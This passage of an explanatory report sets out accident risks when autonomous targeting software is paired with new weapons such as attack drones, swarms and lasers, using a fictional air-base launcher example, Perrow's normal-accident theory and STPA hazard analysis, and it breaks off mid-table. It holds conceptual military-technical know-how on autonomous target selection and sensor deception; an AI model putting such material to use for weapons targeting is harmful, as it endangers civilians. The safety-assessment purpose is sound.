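# Anticipating the risks of joining new weapons to algorithmic systems in military use

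## What is being joined, and what counts as an accident

Armed forces increasingly use software to find, choose and attack targets, and they are fitting that software to new weapons such as long-range attack drones, drone swarms and lasers. Assessing the safety of such a combination means working out in advance how the weapon and software together could harm people nobody meant to attack.

Automatic weapons are not new. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that warships carry defences that detect and engage incoming missiles on their own. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters without an operator from the early 1990s. The naval defences generally fire at a narrow class of military object in surroundings that their crews control. Newer combinations of weapons and algorithms offer less assurance of such limits.

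From here on, a new weapon means one whose speed, numbers, reach, cost or physical effect is outside its users' operating experience. A drone that one army has fought with for years may therefore be new to the next army that buys it. An algorithmic system is software that performs part of a military task, whether programmers wrote its rules or a computer derived them from data. A combined system consists of a new weapon and an algorithmic system, together with their sensors, radio links and operators.

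### What the software does

Detection separates an object from the background of a radar or camera signal. Classification gives the object a label, such as "truck" or "hostile aircraft". Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, applied machine-learning software to masses of battlefield data to recognise and classify targets, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Other programs, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel, combine satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to recommend targets. A person still decides, but the ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

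Selection goes further, because the software determines which object the weapon attacks. Sensors measure heat, shape or speed, and the software compares the measurements with a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a military vehicle. As the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains, the person who switched the weapon on therefore does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried object-recognition software.

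That leaves steering and firing, which includes timing the shot. Software has long steered missiles. Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s already compared camera images of the ground with stored ones, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons.

American policy distinguishes selecting targets from a weapon's other functions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, counts a weapon as semi-autonomous so long as an operator selects the targets, even if software tracks and identifies objects, prioritises targets, times the shot and guides the weapon through its last seconds. The same software can also fall on either side of that line. According to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed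 conflict*, software that recognises targets automatically might advise an officer or control a weapon directly. An officer who gets a wrong label has to look at the screen again, but if the software controls the weapon, the error may kill people.

### Written rules and learned patterns

A rule-based system applies conditions that programmers wrote down. Sensors measure an object's speed, height and course, and identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries an aircraft to confirm that it is friendly. The program might then label an object hostile if the object approaches above a set speed, loses height and returns no IFF reply. The same measurements yield the same label every time, and an investigator can later find the rule responsible. Air defences generally work this way, according to the ICRC. But programmers can write rules only for situations they thought of. Scharre (2016), in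 *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls such systems brittle because they follow their instructions exactly, even where a person would notice that the instructions no longer fit. For example, the conditions above would label a damaged friendly aircraft hostile if it descended fast towards its base with a dead IFF set.

Nobody writes such conditions for a learned classifier. Developers collect thousands of correctly labelled examples, such as images of tanks and lorries, and run them through a chain of calculations that contains many adjustable numbers. A training program compares each output with the correct label and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After training, the classifier takes in a new image as pixel values and produces a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Developers can read every number in the chain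 and still be unable to tell why a given image produced a given label, which is known as the "black box" problem.

Such a classifier can be confident and wrong, where "confident" means only that one label receives a high percentage. Classifiers commonly convert raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 as a last step. Class i, with raw score zᵢ, receives a share equal to e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes. Suppose a classifier has two classes, attack drone and bird, and gives an object raw scores of 6 and 1. The share for "drone" is e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or 99.3 per cent. Now suppose the object is a light aircraft, which never appeared in training. The formula still divides 100 per cent between drone and bird, so if the aircraft scores five points higher as a drone, the output is again 99.3 per cent. The percentage measures how much better one known label fits than the other,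 not whether either fits.

Familiar objects can cause the same trouble when the surroundings change. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on sand, the classifier may have learned to rely on the sand. Specialists call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use a distribution shift. Developers can adjust the percentages so that about nine in ten objects labelled at 90 per cent are labelled correctly, but that holds only while conditions resemble those in which they made the adjustment, and wartime conditions rarely do.

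### The weapons

A one-way attack drone flies to its target and explodes there. The best-known design is Iran's Shahed, a cheap propeller aircraft that carries a substantial warhead over hundreds of miles. *From Shahed to Geran*, by the Washington research institute CSIS (2026), reports that Houthi forces first used it against Saudi Arabia in 2019 and that Russia has fired it at Ukraine since 2022. The United States first used its own version, LUCAS, in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Russia now modifies its drones within weeks, so experience with one version may be of little help in anticipating how the next will behave.

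In a swarm, many drones share data and coordinate their movements, so one person can direct the whole group. In an early lethal example from Ukraine in 2024, ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026).

Interceptor drones destroy other drones in the air. The reason to automate them is speed. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukrainian gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A Ukrainian developer has automated 95 per cent of an interception, from launch to destruction, according to 24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026). That percentage alone is of limited use to a safety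 assessor, who needs to know whether the remaining 5 per cent includes the decision to attack.

Directed-energy weapons damage a target with a beam instead of a projectile. Corpi (2026) reported in *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* that American forces used the Army Multipurpose High Energy Laser against three drones in the Rio Grande Valley on the night of 25 August 2026, and that officials did not at first say which side of the Mexican border the drones were flying on. Military officials said the laser brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026). A beam that misses continues past its target, and a laser with a steady power supply cannot run out of ammunition.

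Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and many can manoeuvre in flight. Russia has fired the Kinzhal, which it classes as hypersonic, at Ukraine since 2022. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers 100 kilometres in about a minute, which puts the defender's software under as much time pressure as the attacker's. Software certainly steers such missiles, but it is much less clear whether it also selects their targets. The Ukrainian intelligence reports in the Molfar study describe Russian drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets, not hypersonic missiles.

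### Three kinds of human control

Scharre distinguishes the kinds of control by what a person can do once the machine is running. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches the common names to the American categories.

| Kind of control | What the machine does | Common name | US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each engagement | Stops and waits for a person's consent | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous |
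| Supervised operation | Acts unless a person stops it | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| No ability to intervene | Acts, and no person can stop it in time | Human out of the loop | Autonomous |

The American directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This includes supervised weapons, so giving a supervisor a stop button does not make such a weapon semi-autonomous.

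The kind of control matters for safety because it determines how long a fault can continue. Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it or it runs out of ammunition. When a person must approve each engagement, the machine's pause for approval is a natural fail-safe, provided that the person notices something wrong. When a person only supervises, the weapon keeps firing while they notice the fault, understand it and act. When no one can intervene, the weapon could, at worst, keep firing until it runs out of ammunition.

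A weapon's hardware does not always show how it is controlled. The Altius, a drone made by the American manufacturer Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators make the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). A change in procedure could remove that step without altering the aircraft.

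Approval can also cover more than one object. American policy lets an operator approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm against such a formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the software is doing most of the target selection, even though a person formally selected the targets. It is doubtful whether the original approval still covers what the drones attack.

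### Accident, sabotage and misuse

Scharre says a system has failed when it no longer behaves as its operator intended. The Department of Defense's definition also includes what the system's designers intended, and it lists causes such as coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". By either definition, the air defence system that fires on the damaged friendly aircraft has failed even though its program worked as written, so a manufacturer cannot disprove the failure by showing that the software met its specification.

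An accident is a harmful event that neither the operators nor an enemy intended. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense also counts unacceptable levels of harm to bystanders around a legitimate target as unintended engagements. An accident can also happen without an unintended engagement, as when a defensive system fails to fire at a real attack and people are killed. For this reason, the department does not accept never engaging targets as a way to minimise failure.

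In sabotage, someone deliberately makes the system misbehave, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2023) separates such attacks from safety failures, which are unintended and arise from the limits of the technology. The distinction matters to an investigator but is little help to a supervisor, because the screen may look the same in both cases and the first task is to stop the firing. Decoys fall somewhere between the two, because nobody has touched the software but the weapon still strikes something its operators did not mean to hit.

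In deliberate misuse, the system does what its operators want, but what they want is unlawful, such as an attack on civilians. Better testing would not prevent this and might make the attack more effective. The risks to anticipate here are therefore accidents, unintended engagements and sabotage. The boundary with misuse is not always clear, however. A commander who sends a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict into a crowded town may intend no civilian deaths, but the ICRC regards a weapon with uncontrollable effects as indiscriminate by nature, and it would be hard to call any resulting deaths an accident.

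### Who has to foresee the failures

The American directive requires designers to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failure, and to give operators a clear view of the system's status and a clear way to switch it off. Testers must try the system under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and look for unanticipated behaviour. They may need to test it again after it enters service if its software or surroundings change.

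Legal reviewers check that the weapon is consistent with the law of war and other applicable law, which they can do only if the engineers can tell them how it will behave. Commanders must use it only in the conditions for which others designed, tested and approved it. They are often best placed to notice that those conditions have changed, but also under the most pressure to carry on regardless.

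Outside overseers see much less. Through the end of 2029, Congress receives a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the department must notify it when officials waive the directive's requirements. A memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. A Senate panel has meanwhile approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

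## Deciding whether a combination creates a new risk

An army that fits new targeting software to a new weapon may already have years of safety records for similar software and similar weapons. Its assessors have to decide whether those records are enough. If the weapon and the software together can do harm that neither would do alone, testing them separately won't reveal it. The assessors must then study the pair as one system, which takes longer and costs more.

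### Comparing four cases

Assessors can check whether a combination creates a new risk by comparing four cases. The weapon is either old or new, and either a person approves each shot or software fires unless a person stops it. The assessors pick one fault, estimate the harm it would do in each case, and work out the interaction effect, which is the harm that appears only when the new weapon and the software are combined.

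Some of these cases have long histories. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) traces weapons that need no guidance after launch back to the sound-tracking torpedoes of the Second World War. Dozens of countries have also used automatic guns as a last defence for their warships. These histories cover algorithmic control of weapons that crews know well, while the history of remotely piloted drones covers newer weapons under close human control. An army that introduces a new weapon and algorithmic control at the same time can't judge the risk simply by combining what it learned from each.

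A fictional system defends an air base with 40 launchers, all running the same software. Each launcher holds 12 interceptor missiles and can launch one every 5 seconds. The software identifies hostile aircraft and fires unless a supervisor stops it, and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a fault, understand it and halt the launcher. The base's previous launchers could fire only once a minute.

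Suppose the software at one launcher starts to label friendly aircraft as hostile. The table shows how many wrong launches occur before someone stops them.

| | A person approves each launch | Software fires unless a person stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Old launcher, one launch a minute | 1 | 1 |
| New launcher, one launch every 5 seconds | 1 | 6 |

When a person must approve each launch, either launcher makes only one wrong launch, because the operator believes the wrong label once, sees the result and refuses the next request. The old launcher under supervised software also makes one, because the supervisor stops it after 30 seconds and it can fire only every 60. The new launcher under supervised software fires at once and then every 5 seconds, so it makes six wrong launches before the supervisor stops it at 30 seconds, just before the seventh.

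So the faster launcher adds nothing by itself, and neither does the supervised software. If the two changes did not affect each other, making both would still lead to one wrong launch. It leads to six:

Interaction effect = 6 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 5

The two subtractions remove the wrong launches that occur when the base makes only one of the changes. Both figures include the one wrong launch that occurs even with the old launcher and human approval, so subtracting them removes that launch twice, and the last term adds it back once. An assessor who tested one change at a time would have seen one wrong launch in every test and could reasonably have passed both changes.

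### What the count assumes

The calculation covers one launcher, although all 40 share the software. It assumes that the fault persists and that another friendly aircraft is always within range. It treats every wrong launch as equally bad, whether or not the missile hits. It also assumes that the supervisor's 30 seconds begin with the first wrong launch, but they may begin later if nothing on the screen looks odd at that moment.

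The most doubtful assumption is that a person who approves one wrong launch will refuse the next. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The operator accepted the label and authorised the shot, which killed the crew. Scharre reports that an Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". If the operator of the new launcher trusts it in the same way and consents to every request for 30 seconds, the launcher makes six wrong launches even with human approval, and the interaction effect is 6 − 6 − 1 + 1 = 0. Despite the zero, the base still suffers six wrong launches. The faster launcher now accounts for the whole increase, and the approval step prevents none of them.

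The effect can also be zero for a good reason. If the supervisor can halt the launcher within 5 seconds, all four cases produce one wrong launch, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. If the supervisor needs 90 seconds, the old launcher fires twice and the new one fires all 12 of its missiles, so the effect rises to 12 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 10. The interaction effect depends on the crew as well as the equipment. A base that gives one supervisor the work of three could create a new risk without changing the launchers or the software.

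These figures don't show how often the fault occurs. If supervised software caused such a fault one-sixth as often as human approval let one through, the average number of wrong launches would be the same. Human approval would still have an important advantage, because a force that makes six separate mistakes has a chance to learn from each before it makes the next.

### A comparison of real and imagined weapons

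Scharre made a similar comparison of four radar-attacking weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting algorithm. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen. Israel's Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself along with the first radar it hits. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. Only one of these requires a person to approve each strike.

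Suppose the algorithm mistakes civilian radars for enemy ones. A HARM or a Harpy can hit only one wrong target. The drone that needs approval might also hit one, but its controller can then refuse further strikes. The autonomous drone can keep striking until it runs out of missiles. If it carried four, for example, the interaction effect would be 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 3.

The count does not include the probability of a wrong strike. A Harpy can hit only one target, but it searches for longer and over a wider area than a HARM, so it is more likely to find a wrong one. An assessor should therefore compare the probability of any wrong strike as well as the number of strikes. Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons carry a "qualitatively different level of risk" from equivalents that need approval. The count supports this conclusion most clearly for weapons that can strike repeatedly.

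Assessors can also easily mistake a large total risk for a large interaction effect. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophic risk as one that could kill at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They think autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach that level soon, given what they cost and how many countries can produce, and that AI in or around nuclear weapons has a much higher potential to do so. But nuclear weapons could kill millions without AI. To find the interaction effect, an assessor would have to subtract the existing danger of nuclear war from the total, leaving only the danger that AI adds.

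### Properties that multiply an error

For supervised weapons, a rough formula gives the number of wrong launches:

Wrong launches ≈ (time to stop the fault ÷ time between launches) × number of weapons with the fault

Ammunition limits the total harm. The formula multiplies the rate of fire by the number of weapons that share a fault, so doubling both quadruples the harm. Each part of the formula corresponds to a kind of new risk.

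When launches come closer together, the time needed to stop them can start to matter, as it does for the new launcher. The assessor should measure how long real supervisors take to stop the launches, counting from the first error rather than the first alarm, and compare that time with the weapon's firing interval.

The number of weapons matters because copies of the same software tend to fail in the same way. Soldiers make mistakes too, but Scharre argues that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one. Assessors can check for this risk by listing everything the weapons share, including software, sensors and updates, and counting how many weapons a single fault could affect.

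Losing communication with a weapon lengthens the time it takes to stop it, possibly until it runs out of missiles or fuel. An enemy may jam the link, or the weapon's own side may choose to cut it. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives the example of a commander who values radio silence, and the surprise it preserves, above an operator's ability to shut the weapon down. The assessor needs to establish what the weapon does when the link fails and how much harm it could do after that.

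Without enough operating data, every number in the formula is uncertain. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line, and nearly crashed. No test had shown what the software would do at the line, though everyone knew where it was. Newer weapons have even less operating history. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* names Russia as the only country to have used hypersonic weapons in combat, and finds no documented battlefield kill by a laser. An American laser has since brought down drones along the Mexican border, but that adds only a few weeks of experience. Promises about a weapon can't replace this data. Officials and contractors called the US Navy's electromagnetic rail gun revolutionary, but the Navy cancelled it in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million. An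 assessor should mark whether each number in a safety claim comes from use, from tests or from the manufacturer, and treat a missing number as unknown rather than low.

Interactions between automated systems can cause failures that no single system would produce alone. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another faster than people could follow, and some experts UNIDIR consulted fear that weapons could interact in a similar way. Testing therefore needs to include other automated systems that react, because scripted targets would not trigger these failures.

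### Perrow's normal accidents

A list of properties helps only with failures that somebody can imagine. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will always produce failures that nobody imagined. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the operators cannot see or did not expect. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one passes straight to the next. Perrow held that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, even if they are rare.

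In Scharre's account of the Three Mile Island accident, moisture from a leaking seal reached an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but their water could not get through because someone had left a valve closed. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and the light for that valve failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

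At the fictional air base, the supervisor's 30 seconds include understanding the fault, and understanding was the slow part at Three Mile Island. If the supervisor took eight minutes, the new launcher would have fired all its missiles within the first minute.

A second Patriot accident, on 2 April 2003, shows a similar pattern in a weapon. The battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the launchers to "ready" without realising or remembering that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire once they were ready. The battery fired, and its missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

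UNIDIR applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in a paper that later writers credit to the researcher John Borrie. The paper argues that many such weapons will be complex and tightly coupled, or will belong to larger systems that are. Learned software makes this worse because it is a "black box". The paper also warns against relying on backups. A reserve parachute helps a skydiver, but in a complex system each backup is another part that can fail or interfere with the rest, and people who trust a backup may take more risks. At the air base, a second program that monitored the first might occasionally shut down a launcher during a real attack, and the supervisor might stop watching because the second program was there.

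Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, extended the argument to AI in general, with two exceptions. A biased program that advises judges can do serious harm, but the courts act slowly enough for people to find errors in its output. In fields such as health care and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, so they have reason to share what they learn. Neither exception holds in battle, where decisions are fast and irreversible and the enemy is trying to make the system fail. Maas suggested building in slack, limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended conditions, and using varied designs so that one error does not affect them all. An armed force can do all three, though each means giving up some speed, flexibility or money.

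CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, makes the broadest version of the argument. He expects "complex, opaque, novel, and interactive technologies" to produce accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, meaning behaviour that systems show only when they interact. He thinks the American military will lose control of its creations several times, and that superior weapons will not stop this because they deter attacks but do not prevent accidents. Danzig also thinks that nobody can reliably estimate the risks and that keeping a person in the loop brings "little and declining benefit", so he wants designers to plan for failure and recovery from the start. If he is right about keeping a person in the loop, the human approval column in the table above is too optimistic and will become more so.

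Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable provides limited information, because any event with some fixed chance of happening will almost certainly happen if people run the risk often enough. A commander cannot use the theory to predict whether an accident will happen next week or in fifty years. The more useful claim is that nobody can list the dangerous combinations beforehand, so some risk remains after every test. The evidence for this is mostly case histories, which writers choose because something went wrong. A fair judgment of the theory also has to consider complex systems that have kept running safely.

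### The high-reliability reply

In the 1980s and 1990s, several researchers studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few errors. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites as examples the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and its submarines, which combine complex technology with excellent safety records. Some scholars have proposed such organisations as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

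The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes the habits of high-reliability organizations in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019). They investigate every anomaly and near miss, and when there are none, they suspect that people have stopped looking. They employ people with different backgrounds so that someone will question the obvious explanation. A small group always tracks what the system is doing and why. Teams practise dealing with surprises, and anyone may halt operations.

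The US Navy adopted many of these habits after the cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. The Navy's overhaul of its training is evidence that an armed force can learn to run an automated weapon more safely, though it may learn only after people have died.

An army can adopt some of these habits before it has ever used a weapon in war. It can invite hostile reviewers, practise responding to surprises and protect people who report faults.

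Learning from near misses is harder. A carrier crew repeats the same operations for years and can recognise a landing that almost went wrong. With some AI systems, as Maas points out, it may be unclear what a near-accident would look like. Suppose the software at the air base gives a friendly airliner a score just below the level at which it would fire. Unless the engineers record and review such scores, nobody learns how close the software came to firing. Frequent modifications, such as Russia's to its attack drones, make it harder still to learn from near misses.

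The right to halt operations helps little if there is no time to use it. Someone who takes 12 seconds to raise the alarm at the new launcher will be too late to stop the first three wrong launches. If the weapon is out of contact, there may be nobody to raise the alarm at all. Perrow's followers see a deeper problem in organising a crew for a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because complex systems need people on the spot who can interpret odd events for themselves, while tightly coupled systems need quick, uniform responses from the centre.

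Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot achieve high reliability. In his example from policing, face recognition software used at 15 public events in South Wales correctly picked out 234 people whom the police wanted to arrest and raised 2,451 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten were wrong. A police force could manage this by having staff check every alarm. But if the same software ran on an officer's body camera during a confrontation with someone who might be armed, the officer would have no time to check. Because only the setting differs, this is a civilian example of an interaction effect.

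The carrier and submarine crews have kept complex and dangerous systems safe for long periods, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Perrow. But their record does not show that an army can be as reliable as soon as a new weapon arrives. *Machine Failing* finds both theories too narrow in scope and looks instead at how armed forces acquire and develop software.

### New in kind, or only graver?

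Not everyone accepts that these systems create new risks. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI brings no vulnerabilities that differ in kind from existing cyber risks. Attackers could corrupt training data, steal a model, deceive sensors or cut cables, but defenders already know these kinds of attack. The consequences change once forces depend on AI to see and decide, because the same attack can leave them unable to follow events in a crisis.

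The argument has considerable support. The experts Kunertova consulted considered people the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power, and human weaknesses such as misplaced trust are not new. She rates as most plausible a future in which armed forces manage the dangers with disciplined cyber security and robust power supplies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise predicts that psychology and the behaviour of organisations will shape nuclear risk more than the technology does. If this is right, armed forces need to apply their existing checks more strictly, and inventing new ones would waste effort.

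Even the air base example fits this view. All six wrong launches come from the same familiar mistake of confusing a friendly aircraft with a hostile one. The interaction effect, which is five, measures how much worse the consequences become, but it is not evidence of a new kind of failure.

Other evidence suggests that a combination can create new risks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* expects machines to reduce some human errors but also to introduce "new and novel types of mistakes". Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image classifiers identified animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in patterns that people see as static or wavy lines. No human lookout would make that mistake, so experience with human lookouts is little help in predicting it. These patterns differ from the decoys that armies have always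 used to fool sensors, which Kunertova could cite as a precedent. A good decoy also looks like its target to people, which is how its designers know that it might work.

The two sides are partly discussing different things. Kunertova asks mainly what an enemy could do to NATO's systems, whereas Perrow's followers focus on failures that happen without one. She accepts that complex AI systems can have normal accidents, and adds that these make it hard to tell sabotage from malfunction. Her evidence comes from published documents, expert interviews, one closed workshop and a set of scenarios, so it shows what informed people expect. The other side relies heavily on accidents in power stations, spacecraft and older weapons. Neither side has many examples of combined systems failing in service.

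Trials could show which of the two views is right if weapons engineers first listed every failure they expected from the weapon, and software and cyber security specialists did the same for the software. Testers would then run the combined system in realistic conditions, with people trying to disrupt it. If nearly every failure was on one of the lists but did more damage than expected, Kunertova would be right. If a substantial share was on neither list and appeared only when the weapon and software worked together, the risk would be new in kind.

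The trials should also compare the system with and without its backups. Kunertova recommends well-rehearsed secondary systems, but UNIDIR warns that added backups can themselves cause accidents. Fewer failures with the backups in place would support Kunertova's recommendation, while new failures would support Perrow's view.

Rare failures may not turn up in a few hundred runs, so a clean set of trials would support Kunertova only weakly. Several failures that nobody had listed would be strong evidence against her. The air base does not need to wait for the results to change its launchers, since five extra missiles endanger friendly crews whether or not the fault behind them is familiar.

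## Tracing how the combined system could strike the wrong target

Engineers who list the failures they expect tend to list ones they have seen before, and they have seen few failures of a new weapon. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives them a fixed order of questions to work through. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) presents it as a way to find the causes of accidents before a system enters service, including accidents in which nothing breaks. The method treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts work out how a person or a program could give a command that is dangerous in the circumstances, or fail to give one that the circumstances require.

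### The four steps

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, meaning anything that people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, such as deaths or a failed mission. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind and the nearby town are not, because the plant's engineers cannot control them. The description of a hazard should not mention a part or a cause. "The radar fails" would be a bad entry because it would focus the analysts on radars, and they could overlook other causes of the same harm.

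Next they draw a diagram of who controls what. Each controller, whether a person or a program, sends commands to whatever it controls and receives information back. It chooses commands using what Leveson and Thomas call a process model, a stored picture of what it controls. In a program this might be a list of aircraft with their positions and labels, and in a person it is what they think is happening. Trouble often starts when the process model stops matching the facts. The diagram alone can reveal faults, such as a person having to give a command without the information needed to choose it, or two people being able to send opposite orders to the same equipment.

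In the third step, the analysts take each command in the drawing and ask what follows if it is missing, if the controller gives it when it should not, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long. Leveson and Thomas say these four cases can be proved to cover every possibility. The analysts record each dangerous case along with the actual circumstances that make it dangerous, since a command such as launch is dangerous only in some circumstances. They must record the case even if a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard does not work. Each entry then becomes a requirement. For example, if it is dangerous to launch in some situation, the system must not launch in it.

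Finally, the analysts work backwards from each dangerous command to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, its rules may be wrong, it may have received a bad order from above, or its picture of the situation may be wrong. The equipment may also have failed to carry out a correct command. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal layout for this step, to help newcomers who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. The earlier steps supply most of the questions, but the analysts have to think of the causes themselves, so two teams may well finish with different lists.

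The analysis can start while the weapon is still a sketch and easy to change. An army can also use it on a finished drone it has bought. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to the most advanced AI models, notes that it identifies causes of loss in systems already in service.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods look for failures. A failure-mode table lists each part, how it might fail, and what would follow. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back, through branches joined by "and" or "or", to the failures that could produce it. If engineers know how often each failure occurs, they can multiply along the "and" branches to get a probability for the accident.

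Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one friendly flight in 100 returns to the air base with a dead IFF set, and one in 100 approaches fast and low enough to look like an attacker. If the two were independent, both would occur on one flight in 10,000. But battle damage can cause both, because it can disable the IFF set and the pilot may then hurry home. If half of the aircraft with dead IFF sets come in fast and low, both occur on 1/100 × 1/2, or one flight in 200, which is fifty times the rate calculated from the tree. An engineer can add battle damage to the tree only if they think of it as a possible cause.

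Calculations of this kind have gone wrong in practice. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson and Thomas accept that the older methods suit electromechanical equipment, whose parts behave much the same alone as when assembled, but they do not think the methods suit systems that depend heavily on software. The air base case supports their view, since neither the faster launcher nor the supervised software produced an extra wrong launch until the base used them together.

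An accident can also happen when no part fails. In one case, US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and a pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed instructions and the software had done what its designers wanted, so even a complete and correct failure-mode table for that aircraft could have omitted this accident.

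A safeguard can also cause the harm. Airliners use thrust reversers to slow down after landing. Because reversers are dangerous in the air, software blocks them until sensors indicate that the wheels are carrying weight. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the sensors did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to work and applied high engine power. With the reversers still blocked, the engines pushed the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

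Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and took less time and money. They are the method's leading advocates, so there is reason to discount this claim somewhat, and the number of causes found is a poor measure of accidents prevented. Better evidence comes from comparisons in which the analysts had not been told about an accident that had already happened. In some of these, only STPA found the accident's cause. However, STPA gives no probabilities, and a commander choosing between two weapons will want some. Fault trees are still useful for estimating them, once analysts have used STPA to identify what the trees should include.

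### The launch command at the air base

At the fictional air base, the losses are deaths among friendly crews and civilians, and damage to the base from a real attack. The analysis has to count damage to the base, or a system that never fired would pass. Three hazards could lead to these losses: an interceptor flies towards an aircraft that is not hostile, wreckage falls where people live, or a hostile drone reaches the base.

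The supervisor can switch the software to automatic operation and can halt the launchers. The software can order a launch. It receives measurements from radar and IFF equipment and sends labels to the supervisor's screen. If the supervisor has no other view of the sky, the drawing shows a weakness even before any faults are considered, because the supervisor has to catch the software's errors using only information from the software.

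The following entries apply the third step to the launch command. A single launch has no duration, so the last two rows cover the order to engage a target, which keeps a launcher firing every 5 seconds.

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The software orders no launch while an attack drone approaches | The drone hits the base |
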